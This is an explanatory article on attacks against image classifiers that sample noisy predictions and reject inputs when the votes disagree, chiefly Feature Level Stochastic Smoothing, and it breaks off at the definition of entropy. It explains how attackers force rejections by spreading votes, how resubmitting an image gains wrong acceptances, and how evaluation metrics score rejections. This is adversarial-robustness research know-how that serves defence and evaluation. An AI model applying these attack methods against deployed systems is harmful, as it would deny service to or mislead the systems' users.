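# Attacks on classifiers that sample their own predictions and reject inputs when the samples disagree

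## How a classifier samples its predictions and decides whether to answer

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Attackers can mislead these networks with adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network choose the wrong class. Some defences add random noise while the network is in use. They run the same image through the network many times with fresh noise and return the class predicted in most runs. If the predictions vary too much, they reject the image and return no class. A classifier whose output depends on noise drawn during use is called a stochastic classifier.

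An attacker can have two aims against a classifier that is able to reject inputs. A small change to an image can make the sampled predictions disagree, so that the system rejects an image it would have classified correctly (a forced rejection). Or the change can make the predictions agree on a wrong class, which the system then returns as its answer (a wrong acceptance). Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing (FLSS) is unusually well documented because its designers attacked their own system with both aims. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues first presented the method at a computer-vision workshop in 2021 and describe it in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023).

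### Adversarial examples and the white-box attacker

Write $c(x)$ for the class that a network assigns to image $x$, and $c^*(x)$ for the true class. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call $x'$ an adversarial example if its distance from $x$ is small and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$. The definition leaves open which distance and how small. FLSS uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and sets the limit at 8/255:

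$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le 8/255.$$

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image, each by at most eight levels. This limit is still in use; *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports the accuracy of a new stochastic defence against attacks within it.

The white-box attacker here has full knowledge of the network's architecture, its weights and the defence. For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values that the defence will draw at test time.

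The standard way to search for adversarial examples under these terms is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

$L$ is the network's loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true class $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The attack uses the gradient to move each pixel value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings any value beyond the limit back within it. The attack repeats this process 100 times in the main FLSS tests. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single full-size step.

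Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their networks were deterministic, and the attack sought only misclassification. An attacker who wants a rejection can use the same loop but must replace the loss $L$ with another quantity, and the clustering result does not guarantee that the final values of that quantity would also cluster.

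PGD also supplies the most successful family of defences, adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the attack and the outer minimisation trains the network against it. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. That left many errors that a defence might avoid by declining to answer the hard cases. FLSS adds its noise on top of adversarial training.

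### Where defences put the noise

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, define a stochastic classifier as a function $f(x, \Theta)$ of an image and a random vector $\Theta$. Its prediction is the expected output over all values of $\Theta$. Nobody can usually compute that expectation, so in practice the system averages over $S$ draws:

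$$f^{\mathcal S}(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(x, \theta_s).$$

The definition is indifferent to where in the network $\Theta$ enters, and designers have tried most of the possible places.

The simplest place to add randomness is the input. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. It abstains when a statistical test cannot separate the two leading classes. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) also describes two purification defences. Both add noise to the image and then run a second process meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise.

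Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's internal units on each run. Engineers normally use it only in training, but some detectors leave it on at test time, measure how much the outputs vary across runs, and flag an image as adversarial when the total variance exceeds a threshold. In *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) build on these detectors by choosing the probability of keeping each unit so that the variance is as low as possible. Clean images should then fall under the threshold more often, while they expect the variance of attacked images to be harder to reduce. This detector can be read as a stochastic classifier with random weights, since switching off a unit is the same as setting its outgoing weights to zero. Other designs add noise to the weights directly. For example, Parametric Noise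 Injection, one of the baselines in the FLSS experiments, learns how much Gaussian noise to add to each weight tensor.

FLSS adds its noise later, to the feature vector, which is the list of numbers the network condenses an image into before it picks a class. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) also perturbs feature vectors. It combines them without retraining and reports recovering up to 68.1% of the classification accuracy lost to attacks.

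Designs also differ in how they combine the draws. Däubener and Fischer's formula averages the class probabilities, whereas randomised smoothing counts votes. The two methods can pick different winners. Suppose two draws give "cat" a probability of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, and a third gives "cat" 0.01 and "dog" 0.99. "Cat" wins the vote two to one, but "dog" has the higher average probability, at about 0.66 to 0.34. FLSS counts votes, which in its designers' experiments improved accuracy under attack more than a threshold on averaged probabilities did.

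### From image to random feature vector

FLSS has two parts. The encoder, a standard network called ResNet-18 without its last layer, turns an image into two vectors of 512 numbers each: a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$. The system then draws a vector $\epsilon$ of standard Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate, and passes the result to a small classifier head $M$:

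$$C(x,\epsilon) = M\big(\mu(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \epsilon\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. $M$ returns a probability for every class, and in the main experiments it is a single layer. Addepalli and colleagues write $\Sigma$ for the second vector and call it the variance. But the formula multiplies the noise by $\Sigma$ directly, so $\Sigma$ acts as a standard deviation, and the variance of the features is its square. The extra layer that produces the two vectors makes the network about 5% larger than an ordinary ResNet-18.

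The reparameterisation trick, also used in generative models called variational autoencoders, writes the draw as a mean plus scaled noise instead of sampling from a Gaussian inside the network. Once $\epsilon$ has a value, the class probabilities are a differentiable function of the pixels. Training needs this differentiability, which also lets an attacker use PGD to follow the gradient through the noisy layer without a workaround.

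Training alternates between two steps on each batch of 128 images. For the first, the procedure attacks each image with ten steps of PGD, holding one draw of $\epsilon$ fixed so that the attack pursues a steady target. An eleventh step perturbs the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation. The network then learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \ell_{CE}(C(\tilde x,\epsilon), y) + 0.01\,KL_1 + KL_2 + 0.1\,KL_3,$$

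where $\tilde x$ is the attacked image. The second step uses only the clean image $x$ and a new draw $\epsilon'$:

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \ell_{CE}(C(x,\epsilon'), y) + 0.01\,KL_1 + KL_4.$$

In both, $\ell_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the true class a high probability. The other terms are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another and are zero only when the two are identical.

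- $KL_1 = KL(\mathcal N(\mu(x),\sigma(x)^2)\parallel\mathcal N(0,I))$ keeps the feature distribution of a clean image close to a standard Gaussian.
- $KL_2 = KL(\mathcal N(\mu(\tilde x),\sigma(\tilde x)^2)\parallel\mathcal N(\mu(x),\sigma(x)^2))$ keeps the features of an attacked image close to those of the clean original.
- $KL_3 = KL(C(\tilde x,\epsilon)\parallel C(\tilde x,0))$ makes the prediction for an attacked image the same with noise as without it.
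- $KL_4 = KL(C(x,\epsilon')\parallel C(x,0))$ does this for clean images, so that the system rejects fewer of them.

$KL_1$ pulls against $KL_3$ and $KL_4$. An encoder could make its noisy predictions agree perfectly by shrinking the spread to nothing, and the whole scheme would then collapse into a deterministic classifier that never sees a disagreement. The standard formula for this divergence,

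$$KL_1 = \tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big),$$

makes that expensive, since the logarithm sends the penalty to infinity as any $\sigma_j$ approaches zero. The danger seems to have been smaller than the formula suggests. When Addepalli and colleagues trained without $KL_1$, sampling still changed the network's accuracy on clean images, from 80.08% to 77.42%, which it could not have done if the noise had vanished.

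$KL_2$ matters most. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack, counted over accepted images, from 56.16% to 41.92%, while removing any one of the other terms lowered it by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points. So although the system rejects on disagreement, the term that contributes most to its accuracy under attack limits how far an attacker can move the features and has nothing to do with votes.

### The vote and the threshold

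At test time the encoder processes an image once. The system then draws 100 noise vectors, sends the resulting feature vectors through the head, and counts the predictions for each class. Because only the small head runs 100 times, the extra computation is about 2% on the graphics card the designers used. The class with the most predictions is the candidate answer, and the system accepts the image only if that class's count exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 32 on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

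Addepalli and colleagues also doubled the spread of the noise at test time relative to training, so the features become $\mu(x) + 2\sigma(x)\odot\epsilon$. Before any rejection, this lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 77.68%, from 80.51% with the mean vector alone. They credit the doubling with a gain of 2.1 points in accuracy on accepted images under attack. But the two results they compare also use different rejection rules, low confidence with the normal spread and a vote with the doubled spread, so the gain may come from either change or from both.

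Any voting defence needs a carefully chosen amount of noise. The designers tried the same rule on ordinary adversarially trained networks, adding uniform noise of up to 32/255 to each pixel. With less noise, the networks rejected almost no inputs, and with more, they became much less accurate on clean images.

Invented votes show how the rule treats a photograph of a dog:

| Version of the image | Dog | Cat | Horse | Deer | Outcome |
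|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71 | 18 | 7 | 4 | Accepted as dog |
| Altered, two classes nearly level | 51 | 47 | 1 | 1 | Accepted as dog |
| Altered, votes scattered | 30 | 28 | 23 | 19 | Rejected |
| Altered, cat slightly ahead | 31 | 34 | 20 | 15 | Accepted as cat |

The designers call this rule a "majority vote," although the winning class needs only a third of the votes. In the second row, the predictions split almost evenly between two classes and the system still answers. An attacker who wants a rejection must hold every class to 32 votes or fewer. Three classes with 32 votes each account for only 96 of the 100, so the predictions have to spread over at least four classes. Pushing an image to the boundary between "dog" and "cat", where many attacks on ordinary classifiers end up, therefore does not get it rejected. The system accepts a wrong answer, as in the last row, if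 "cat" gets just 33 votes and every other class gets fewer.

To limit needless refusals, Addepalli and colleagues set the threshold at 32, so that at most 10% of clean images would be classified correctly but still rejected. They applied the same criterion to the competing defences. The limit does not count clean images that the system would have got wrong, so total rejections can exceed 10%. Before rejection, the system classified 77.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. If the rule used its whole allowance, 67.68% of all clean images were both correct and accepted. Since the reported accuracy on accepted clean images is 89.63%, the system would have accepted about 75.5% of the clean test set and rejected nearly a quarter.

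Addepalli and colleagues also picked the threshold using the same test images on which they reported accuracy. They acknowledge that a deployed system would use separate validation images, and explain that they wanted a strictly fair comparison between methods. The bias is probably small, because the procedure tunes only one whole number on thousands of images and gives every competing method the same advantage. But the threshold was chosen to meet the 10% limit on the test images, and whether the limit would hold on new photographs is unknown.

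### The same image, a different decision

The leading class's share of 100 random predictions estimates $q$, the true probability that a single draw names that class. With infinitely many draws, the share would equal $q$ exactly. *Stochastic Security* (2020) similarly notes that when outputs are averaged, the expected classifier is deterministic even though every sample from it is random. With 100 draws, the number of votes for the leading class follows a binomial distribution, with a standard deviation of about 4.7 votes near the threshold. An unchanged image can therefore pass on one submission and fail on the next.

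Suppose an unattacked photograph has a probability of 0.40 per draw for "dog", with the remainder spread evenly over the other nine classes. "Dog" gets 40 votes on average, but about 6% of the time it gets 32 or fewer and the photograph is rejected. The chance of at least one rejection is about 47% over ten submissions and 96% over fifty. Addepalli and colleagues observe more generally that a clean image is likely to be rejected at least once as the number of evaluations grows without limit. In practice this matters for borderline images. The dog with 71 expected votes would be rejected only if its count fell more than eight standard deviations below the average, which is too rare to see in any realistic number of submissions.

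Random sampling also helps an attacker who wants a wrong answer. Suppose an altered image gives the wrong class, "cat", a probability of 0.28 per draw and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The system usually rejects the image, but "cat" gets the 33 votes it needs roughly one time in six. If the attacker submits the same file ten times, the system has about an 82% chance of accepting a wrong answer at least once, and the attacker needs no further computation.

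Lucas and colleagues use the term Nag Factor for the advantage an attacker gains by resubmitting the same image until a stochastic classifier mislabels it. If the classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$ on each try, it labels it correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows unless $p$ is one. A deterministic classifier gives the same label every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a copy that reused the same noise for every prediction. Against an attacker who only resubmitted images, the random version did worse at every number of noisy copies they tried, including the 100 used in the original design. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) argues against randomising its own method because an attacker could repeat one query until two different outputs appeared,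 and then tell which of them to trust.

More draws reduce the fluctuation, but slowly. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the vote share tenfold, from 4.7 percentage points to about half a point. Drawing the 100 noise vectors once and reusing them for every image removes the fluctuation. The vote is then a fixed function of the pixels, so the borderline photograph is either always accepted or always rejected.

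Classifiers that combine many noisy draws apparently keep their protection when the noise is fixed. Lucas and colleagues used PGD to attack randomised smoothing with fixed and with fresh noise, and found that the accuracy of the two versions converged at around five noisy copies per prediction. They concluded that the benefit comes from combining predictions around the original image, not from the attacker's ignorance of the noise. Fixing the noise did weaken DiffPure, a purification defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise, although alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%. FLSS uses 100 draws, so it looks much more like the smoothing case, but Lucas and colleagues did not test it.

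Addepalli and colleagues used fixed noise vectors wherever they ran a series of attacks on one image. With fresh noise, each extra attack would have given the classifier another chance to fail at random, and some failures would have been due to luck rather than the attack. Their published results therefore describe a classifier whose noise stays the same from one attack to the next. A deployment that drew fresh noise for every query would also face attackers who resubmit images. From a statistical test on the two leading classes, they also put the chance of a wrong prediction at 0.0045 for images reported as correctly classified. The acceptance rule does not enforce any such margin between the classes. It depends only on the leading class's count, so a 33-to-32 result passes as readily as 33 to 10.

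## What counts as a successful attack when the classifier may refuse

An attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds if the classifier returns the wrong class. If the classifier can also reject inputs, success depends on whether the attacker wants it to accept an input and misclassify it or to reject the input.

The harm caused by a rejection depends on the application. Addepalli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier rejects an input at high speed, when the driver may not be able to take control in time. In a photo archive that passes rejected images to a human sorter, a rejection adds a few seconds of work. Researchers have disagreed about how to score rejections under attack, and the choice of measure can change which of two defences ranks higher.

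### Measures over every attack tried

Addepalli and colleagues evaluate each test image against a whole set of attacks and keep the worst result. Write $D(x')=1$ if the system rejects image $x'$ and $D(x')=0$ if it accepts it, $C(x')$ for the class it predicts, $y_i$ for the true class of test image $i$, and $\mathcal A(x_i)$ for all images within 8/255 of it. They define three sets:

$$S_{FC}=\{i : D(x')=0 \text{ and } C(x')=y_i \text{ for every } x'\in\mathcal A(x_i)\}$$

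$$S_{FW}=\{i : D(x')=0 \text{ and } C(x')\neq y_i \text{ for some } x'\in\mathcal A(x_i)\}$$

$$R=\{i : D(x')=1 \text{ for some } x'\in\mathcal A(x_i)\}$$

FC, FW and the maximum percentage rejection (MPR) are the sizes of these sets as percentages of the test images. FC covers images that the system always accepts and always gets right. FW covers images for which at least one attack produces a wrong acceptance, and MPR covers those that at least one attack gets rejected. The headline score is accuracy on accepted inputs:

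$$\text{accuracy on accepted inputs}=\frac{FC}{FC+FW}.$$

Evaluators can't test every image in $\mathcal A(x_i)$, so they run several attacks. They take the intersection of the results for FC and the union for FW and MPR, so adding an attack can only lower FC and raise the other two. Every published FW or MPR is therefore a lower bound, and every published accuracy on accepted inputs is an upper bound.

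The choice of attacks can greatly change the result. Addepalli and colleagues tested a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) that rejected images when its confidence was low. Under five attacks, FC was 44.06 and FW was 25.45, for an accuracy of 63.38%. They then used six attacks, three of which try to widen the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. FC stayed at 44.06, but FW rose to 39.05 and accuracy fell to 53.01%. The second set produced more confident mistakes on images that were already outside FC, and a rejection rule based on confidence accepts such mistakes.

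### Reading one row of results

In a separate test of attacks designed for FLSS, Addepalli and colleagues used a class-balanced subset of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and included ordinary PGD for comparison. For PGD, FC was 42.4, FW was 20.5 and MPR was 43.6. Accuracy on accepted inputs is then

$$\frac{42.4}{42.4+20.5}=\frac{42.4}{62.9}=67.4\%.$$

The three percentages add up to 106.5, so some images must count toward more than one of them. This is normal with several attacks, because one attack may get a photograph of a dog rejected while another gets it accepted as a cat, and the photograph then counts toward both FW and MPR. But this row names only one attack, and a single decision per image would make the total exactly 100. The excess may arise because the count also includes the unaltered image, which belongs to $\mathcal A(x_i)$ as a change of size zero.

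If each image is counted once, the system did not always answer correctly but never accepted a wrong answer on $100-62.9=37.1\%$ of images. Before the threshold was applied, the vote was right on 53.3% of the attacked images and wrong on 46.7%. The rejection rule thus removed about 26.2 percentage points of wrong answers and 10.9 points of right ones. That is a useful trade if rejections do little harm, but nearly a third of the answers the system still gives under this attack are wrong.

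### Rejections before any attack

MPR includes images that the system would have rejected without an attacker, so measuring how many rejections an attack causes requires the rejection rate on clean images. For FLSS on CIFAR-10, that rate is about 24.5%, by the arithmetic given earlier. Images that the vote classified correctly account for 10 points of this, and images that it misclassified account for about 14.5. If the threshold used only 9 points of its 10% allowance, the rate would be 23.4%.

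The same calculation works for the other defences in the main comparison, which used the full test set and six attacks. The share of clean images accepted is the share both accepted and correctly classified, divided by the accuracy on accepted clean images. The second column below shows the share rejected, and the last column subtracts that share from MPR.

| Dataset and defence | Clean images rejected (derived), % | MPR, % | Difference, points |
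|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training with a confidence threshold | 19.7 | 44.2 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AWP with a confidence threshold | 20.8 | 44.0 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FLSS with voting | 24.5 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training with a confidence threshold | 37.9 | 59.1 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100, FLSS with voting | 49.6 | 65.6 | 16.0 |

The difference is the minimum number of forced rejections. The true number may be higher, because an attack can also make the system accept images that it would have rejected when clean.

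The attacks add slightly fewer rejections to FLSS than to the other defences. FLSS looks easier to push into rejection on MPR alone because MPR also counts the images it rejects without an attack. On CIFAR-100, it rejects about half of all clean images, although its accuracy on the ones it accepts is a respectable 74.35%.

For the PGD test, subtracting the clean rate of 24.5% from the MPR of 43.6% leaves at least 19 points of forced rejections. This figure is approximate because one rate is for 1,000 images and the other is derived from the full test set. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, and the same six attacks gave an MPR of 49.5% on the subset and 47.42% on the full set. Both effects are much too small to explain the gap between 24.5% and 43.6%.

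### High accuracy on very few answers

Accuracy on accepted inputs does not count rejections, so a system that rejects 99 images in 100 and classifies the remaining one correctly scores 100%. An attacker who forces rejections can raise the score. For instance, an attack that increases the entropy of FLSS's output makes FLSS reject 50.8% of images, but accuracy on accepted inputs is 84.19%, compared with 67.4% under PGD.

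Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training (CCAT) is the clearest case. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to lose confidence as an image moves away from the original. The system then rejects images with low confidence. For an attacked image with perturbation $\delta$, the network learns to predict

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\text{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}.$$

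Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the true class, $1/K$ spreads it evenly over the $K$ classes, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change used in training. The exponent $\rho$ is 10, so the target confidence in the true class falls steeply as the change grows. On CIFAR-10, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, a change of a single colour level (1/255) gives $\lambda\approx0.25$, so the classifier is trained to give the true class a confidence of only about 0.32.

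That training applies to attacked images, but it also makes CCAT reject images with random noise. Addepalli and colleagues added noise of 1/255 to CIFAR-10 images and set CCAT's threshold so that at most 1% of clean images were classified correctly but rejected. CCAT then rejected 78.6% of the noisy images. It accepted and correctly classified 20.97% (FC) and accepted but misclassified 0.43% (FW), so its accuracy on accepted inputs was 97.99%. An undefended network classified 92.4% of images with this noise correctly and rejected none. With noise of 4/255, CCAT accepted only three of 10,000 images and classified two of them correctly, for an accuracy of 66.66% on accepted inputs.

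Under the six attacks at 8/255, the ratio fails in the opposite direction. With a 10% allowance for rejecting correctly classified clean images, CCAT had an MPR of 100%, so the attacks could push every test image into rejection. No image stayed in FC, and accuracy on accepted inputs was zero. But CCAT's FW of 8.52 was the lowest in the comparison, against 33.69 for FLSS. A user who cares only about wrong acceptances would therefore choose CCAT, even though FLSS has the higher ratio.

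The low FW is misleading, though. Stutz and colleagues designed an attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class, because low-confidence mistakes do not defeat CCAT. When Addepalli and colleagues used a version of it with smaller perturbations, FW rose to 28.56 with the same 10% allowance. The 8/255 limit also permits these smaller perturbations, so the true FW at that limit must be at least 28.56. In their own evaluation, Stutz and colleagues used a 1% allowance, a limit of 0.03 and many more restarts, and measured an error of 68.4% among the images that could pass the threshold.

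Addepalli and colleagues also combined the two defences by sending every image that CCAT rejects to FLSS for a second decision. This cut the rejection rate under 1/255 noise to 25.4%, with an accuracy of 89.49% on accepted images. However, the combination was more vulnerable to the confidence-maximising attack, with an FW of 30.47 compared with 25.73 for FLSS alone. Images that CCAT accepts skip the FLSS vote threshold, so an attacker has two ways to get an image accepted.

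Reporting coverage, the share of inputs accepted, alongside accuracy would reveal these cases. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes reporting both as the usual practice for models that may withhold a prediction. The two numbers still don't determine how much a rejection should count against a system.

### Whether rejecting an altered image is an error

The oldest approach assigns a fixed loss to each rejection. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) describes the classical version, in which the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and $c$ for a rejection, where $c$ is between 0 and 0.5. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to reject when the probability of the most likely class is below $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.2, for example, the system should answer only when that probability is at least 80%.

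Counting each rejection as a fixed fraction of an error makes the results above comparable. On clean CIFAR-10 images, FLSS's threshold removes about 14.5 points of errors and produces 24.5 points of rejections, so it improves the combined score if a rejection counts as less than about 0.59 of an error. Under PGD, the break-even weight is about 0.71, using the 37.1% rejection rate. For CCAT to do better than the ordinary network under 1/255 noise, a rejection must count as less than about 0.09 of an error.

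Work on detecting adversarial examples charges for rejections only when the image is clean. An altered image is an intrusion in this view, and rejecting it is what the detector is for. Stutz and colleagues choose CCAT's threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They then measure

$$\text{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\text{images with an altered version that is accepted and wrong}}{\text{images with an altered version that is accepted}},$$

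where $\tau$ is the confidence threshold and an unaltered image counts as a version with a change of zero. An image that an attacker can get rejected, but never wrongly accepted, adds nothing to the numerator. The attacker gains nothing by this measure from forcing a rejection.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that not counting rejections as errors rewards classifiers for rejecting images they could have classified. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy of 75.50% when rejections of altered images weren't counted as errors. But for 99.30% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02, or about five grey levels, was enough to cause a rejection. In the paper's example, a car's classifier rejects a perturbed speed-limit sign, and a person may have to adjust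 the speed.

They propose a cost that depends on the size of the change. Rejecting a clean image costs the most, and the cost $\ell^{\text{rej}}(r)$ never increases as the distance $r$ from the original grows. Two versions are

$$\ell^{\text{rej}}(r)=\mathbf 1\{r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell^{\text{rej}}(r)=\Big(1-\frac r\varepsilon\Big)^t.$$

The step loss charges the full price for rejections within a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the attacker's limit $\varepsilon$ and nothing beyond it. The ramp loss falls gradually, at a rate set by $t$. The total robust loss lets the attacker choose whichever failure costs the system more:

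$$L_\varepsilon=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\max\big(\mathbf 1\{x'\text{ accepted and wrong}\},\ \mathbf 1\{x'\text{ rejected}\}\,\ell^{\text{rej}}(\|x'-x\|)\big)\Big].$$

Consider a photograph of a dog that the system accepts and classifies correctly when unaltered. The smallest change that gets it rejected is 2/255, and no change up to 8/255 produces a wrong acceptance. The measures score it as follows:

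| Measure | Result for the photograph |
|---|---|
| Standard robust error, where any rejection is an error | Counts as an error |
| RErr, as used for CCAT | Counts as a success |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs, as used for FLSS | Left out of the ratio, but counted in MPR |
| Step loss with $\alpha_0=0.1$ | Costs 0 |
| Ramp loss with $t=1$ | Costs 0.75 |

Because the harm from rejections and errors varies by application, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve instead of one loss. For each fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of images for which either a change within $\alpha\varepsilon$ causes a rejection or an error, or a change within $\varepsilon$ causes a wrong acceptance. At $\alpha=0$, only rejections of clean images count as failures, and at $\alpha=1$ every rejection does. The ramp loss with $t=1$ is the average height of the curve.

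Measuring the curve takes separate attacks for the two aims. Chen and colleagues built theirs around their own defence, which rejects an image if a short PGD search nearby finds a different prediction. Let $h_j(z)$ be the probability the network gives class $j$ for image $z$, and $T(z)$ the image where the defence's search ends. The inner attack looks for a rejection within $\alpha\varepsilon$. Its usually strongest version makes the network as unsure as possible:

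$$x'=\arg\max_{\|z-x\|\le\alpha\varepsilon}\big[-\log\max_j h_j(z)\big].$$

The outer attack looks for a wrong acceptance anywhere within $\varepsilon$. For each wrong class $j$ it solves

$$x''_j=\arg\max_{\|z-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big[\log h_j(z)+\log h_j(T(z))\big]$$

and keeps the class with the highest value. Both terms must be high, since the defence accepts the mistake only if the prediction is the same before and after its search.

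With these attacks, CCAT's total loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.723 when the only rejections penalized were those of clean inputs, and it rose to 1.000, the worst possible value, at $\alpha_0=0.05$. The loss of an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold went from 0.500 to 0.501. The better-known variant of the new defence, which uses standard adversarial training, stayed at 0.433. CCAT's problem is therefore specific to how it was trained and does not affect every classifier that can reject.

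In the CIFAR-10 result, the limit is 8/255, so $\alpha_0=0.05$ allows a change of only 0.4/255. This is less than one colour level, so an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file cannot make it. The MNIST figure and the test with 1/255 noise do not have this problem, and they support the same criticism.

Chen and colleagues' loss is also of little use for assessing an attacker who wants rejections and is willing to use the full limit. The ramp loss is zero for a rejection at $r=\varepsilon$, and the step loss is zero for one beyond $\alpha_0\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues argue that large changes can make an image hard to classify, so rejection may be the best remaining option. That is reasonable for judging the classifier's decision, but MPR or the curve at $\alpha=1$ is a better guide to whether an attacker can stop a service from answering.

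### Measuring risk and coverage under attack since 2025

More recent work accounts for both failures, usually by limiting one and minimising the other. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) uses a strict version from learning theory. It requires the learner to make no mistakes on a sequence of inputs chosen by an adversary, and aims to bound how often the learner abstains. Image classifiers are far from error-free under attack, so experimental work has to tolerate some wrong acceptances.

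Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, minimise the error rate on accepted attacked images while requiring the system to accept at least a set share of them. They compared six established adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. When the error rate on accepted images was held at 5%, three strong methods could accept only 26%, 23% and 18% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. The method that accepted 23% was no better at choosing which images to reject than the one that accepted 26%, although it classified more attacked images correctly when it had to answer all of them (55.4% against 52.4%).

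Sournac and colleagues conclude more broadly that gains in robustness often come with worse uncertainty estimates. Their averages support this, but they combine clean and attacked images. In their results with basic data augmentation, the two established methods with the highest accuracy under attack also had the best risk-coverage scores there, but did worse on clean images. The trade-off in those results is mainly between performance on attacked images and performance on clean ones.

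Even these low coverage figures may be optimistic, because AutoAttack searches for misclassified inputs without optimizing for confidence in the wrong answer. Addepalli and colleagues found it strong enough for measuring accuracy before rejection, but attacks that widen the wrong class's margin were much better at exposing the errors that remain after rejection. The benchmark also has no attack designed to force rejections.

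An attacker can also force rejections without altering any images. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone who controls a model's training can make the model artificially uncertain about a chosen region of inputs, and so deny service there while keeping overall accuracy high. Rabanser proposes checking whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. This audit would guard against a dishonest provider, but it would not stop an outside attacker from altering an image until an honestly trained model rejects it.

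## Making the sampled predictions disagree: vote spreading and entropy maximisation

An attacker who wants FLSS to reject a CIFAR-10 image must spread the 100 votes over at least four classes, with no more than 32 votes for any class. On CIFAR-100, where the threshold is 23, the votes must cover at least five classes, because four classes could hold only 92.

An attack on an ordinary classifier needs to promote only one wrong class. For the photograph with 71 votes for "dog", 18 for "cat", 7 for "horse" and 4 for "deer", moving votes from "dog" to "cat" eventually changes the answer but never causes a rejection, because one of the two always has at least 45 votes. To force a rejection, the attacker must take at least 39 votes from "dog". "Cat" can receive at most 14 of these without itself having too many votes for a rejection, so the other 25 must go to classes to which the network assigns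 low probability.

Write $C_j(x',\epsilon)$ for the probability that the network gives class $j$ when it sees the altered image $x'$ with noise $\epsilon$, and $q_k(x')$ for the chance that a single noisy prediction names class $k$. The objective that matches the rejection rule exactly is

$$\min_{x'}\;\max_k\; q_k(x'),\qquad q_k(x')=P_\epsilon\big[\arg\max_j C_j(x',\epsilon)=k\big].$$

PGD cannot optimise this objective directly because the gradient of the vote count is zero almost everywhere. A vote changes only when a different class takes the lead in that prediction, so a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves all 100 votes the same. The attacker needs a surrogate objective, a differentiable quantity to optimise in place of the accept-or-reject decision. Addepalli and colleagues tried four surrogates for forcing rejections, and entropy was the most effective.

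### Entropy and the vote count

The entropy of a set of class probabilities $p$ is

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

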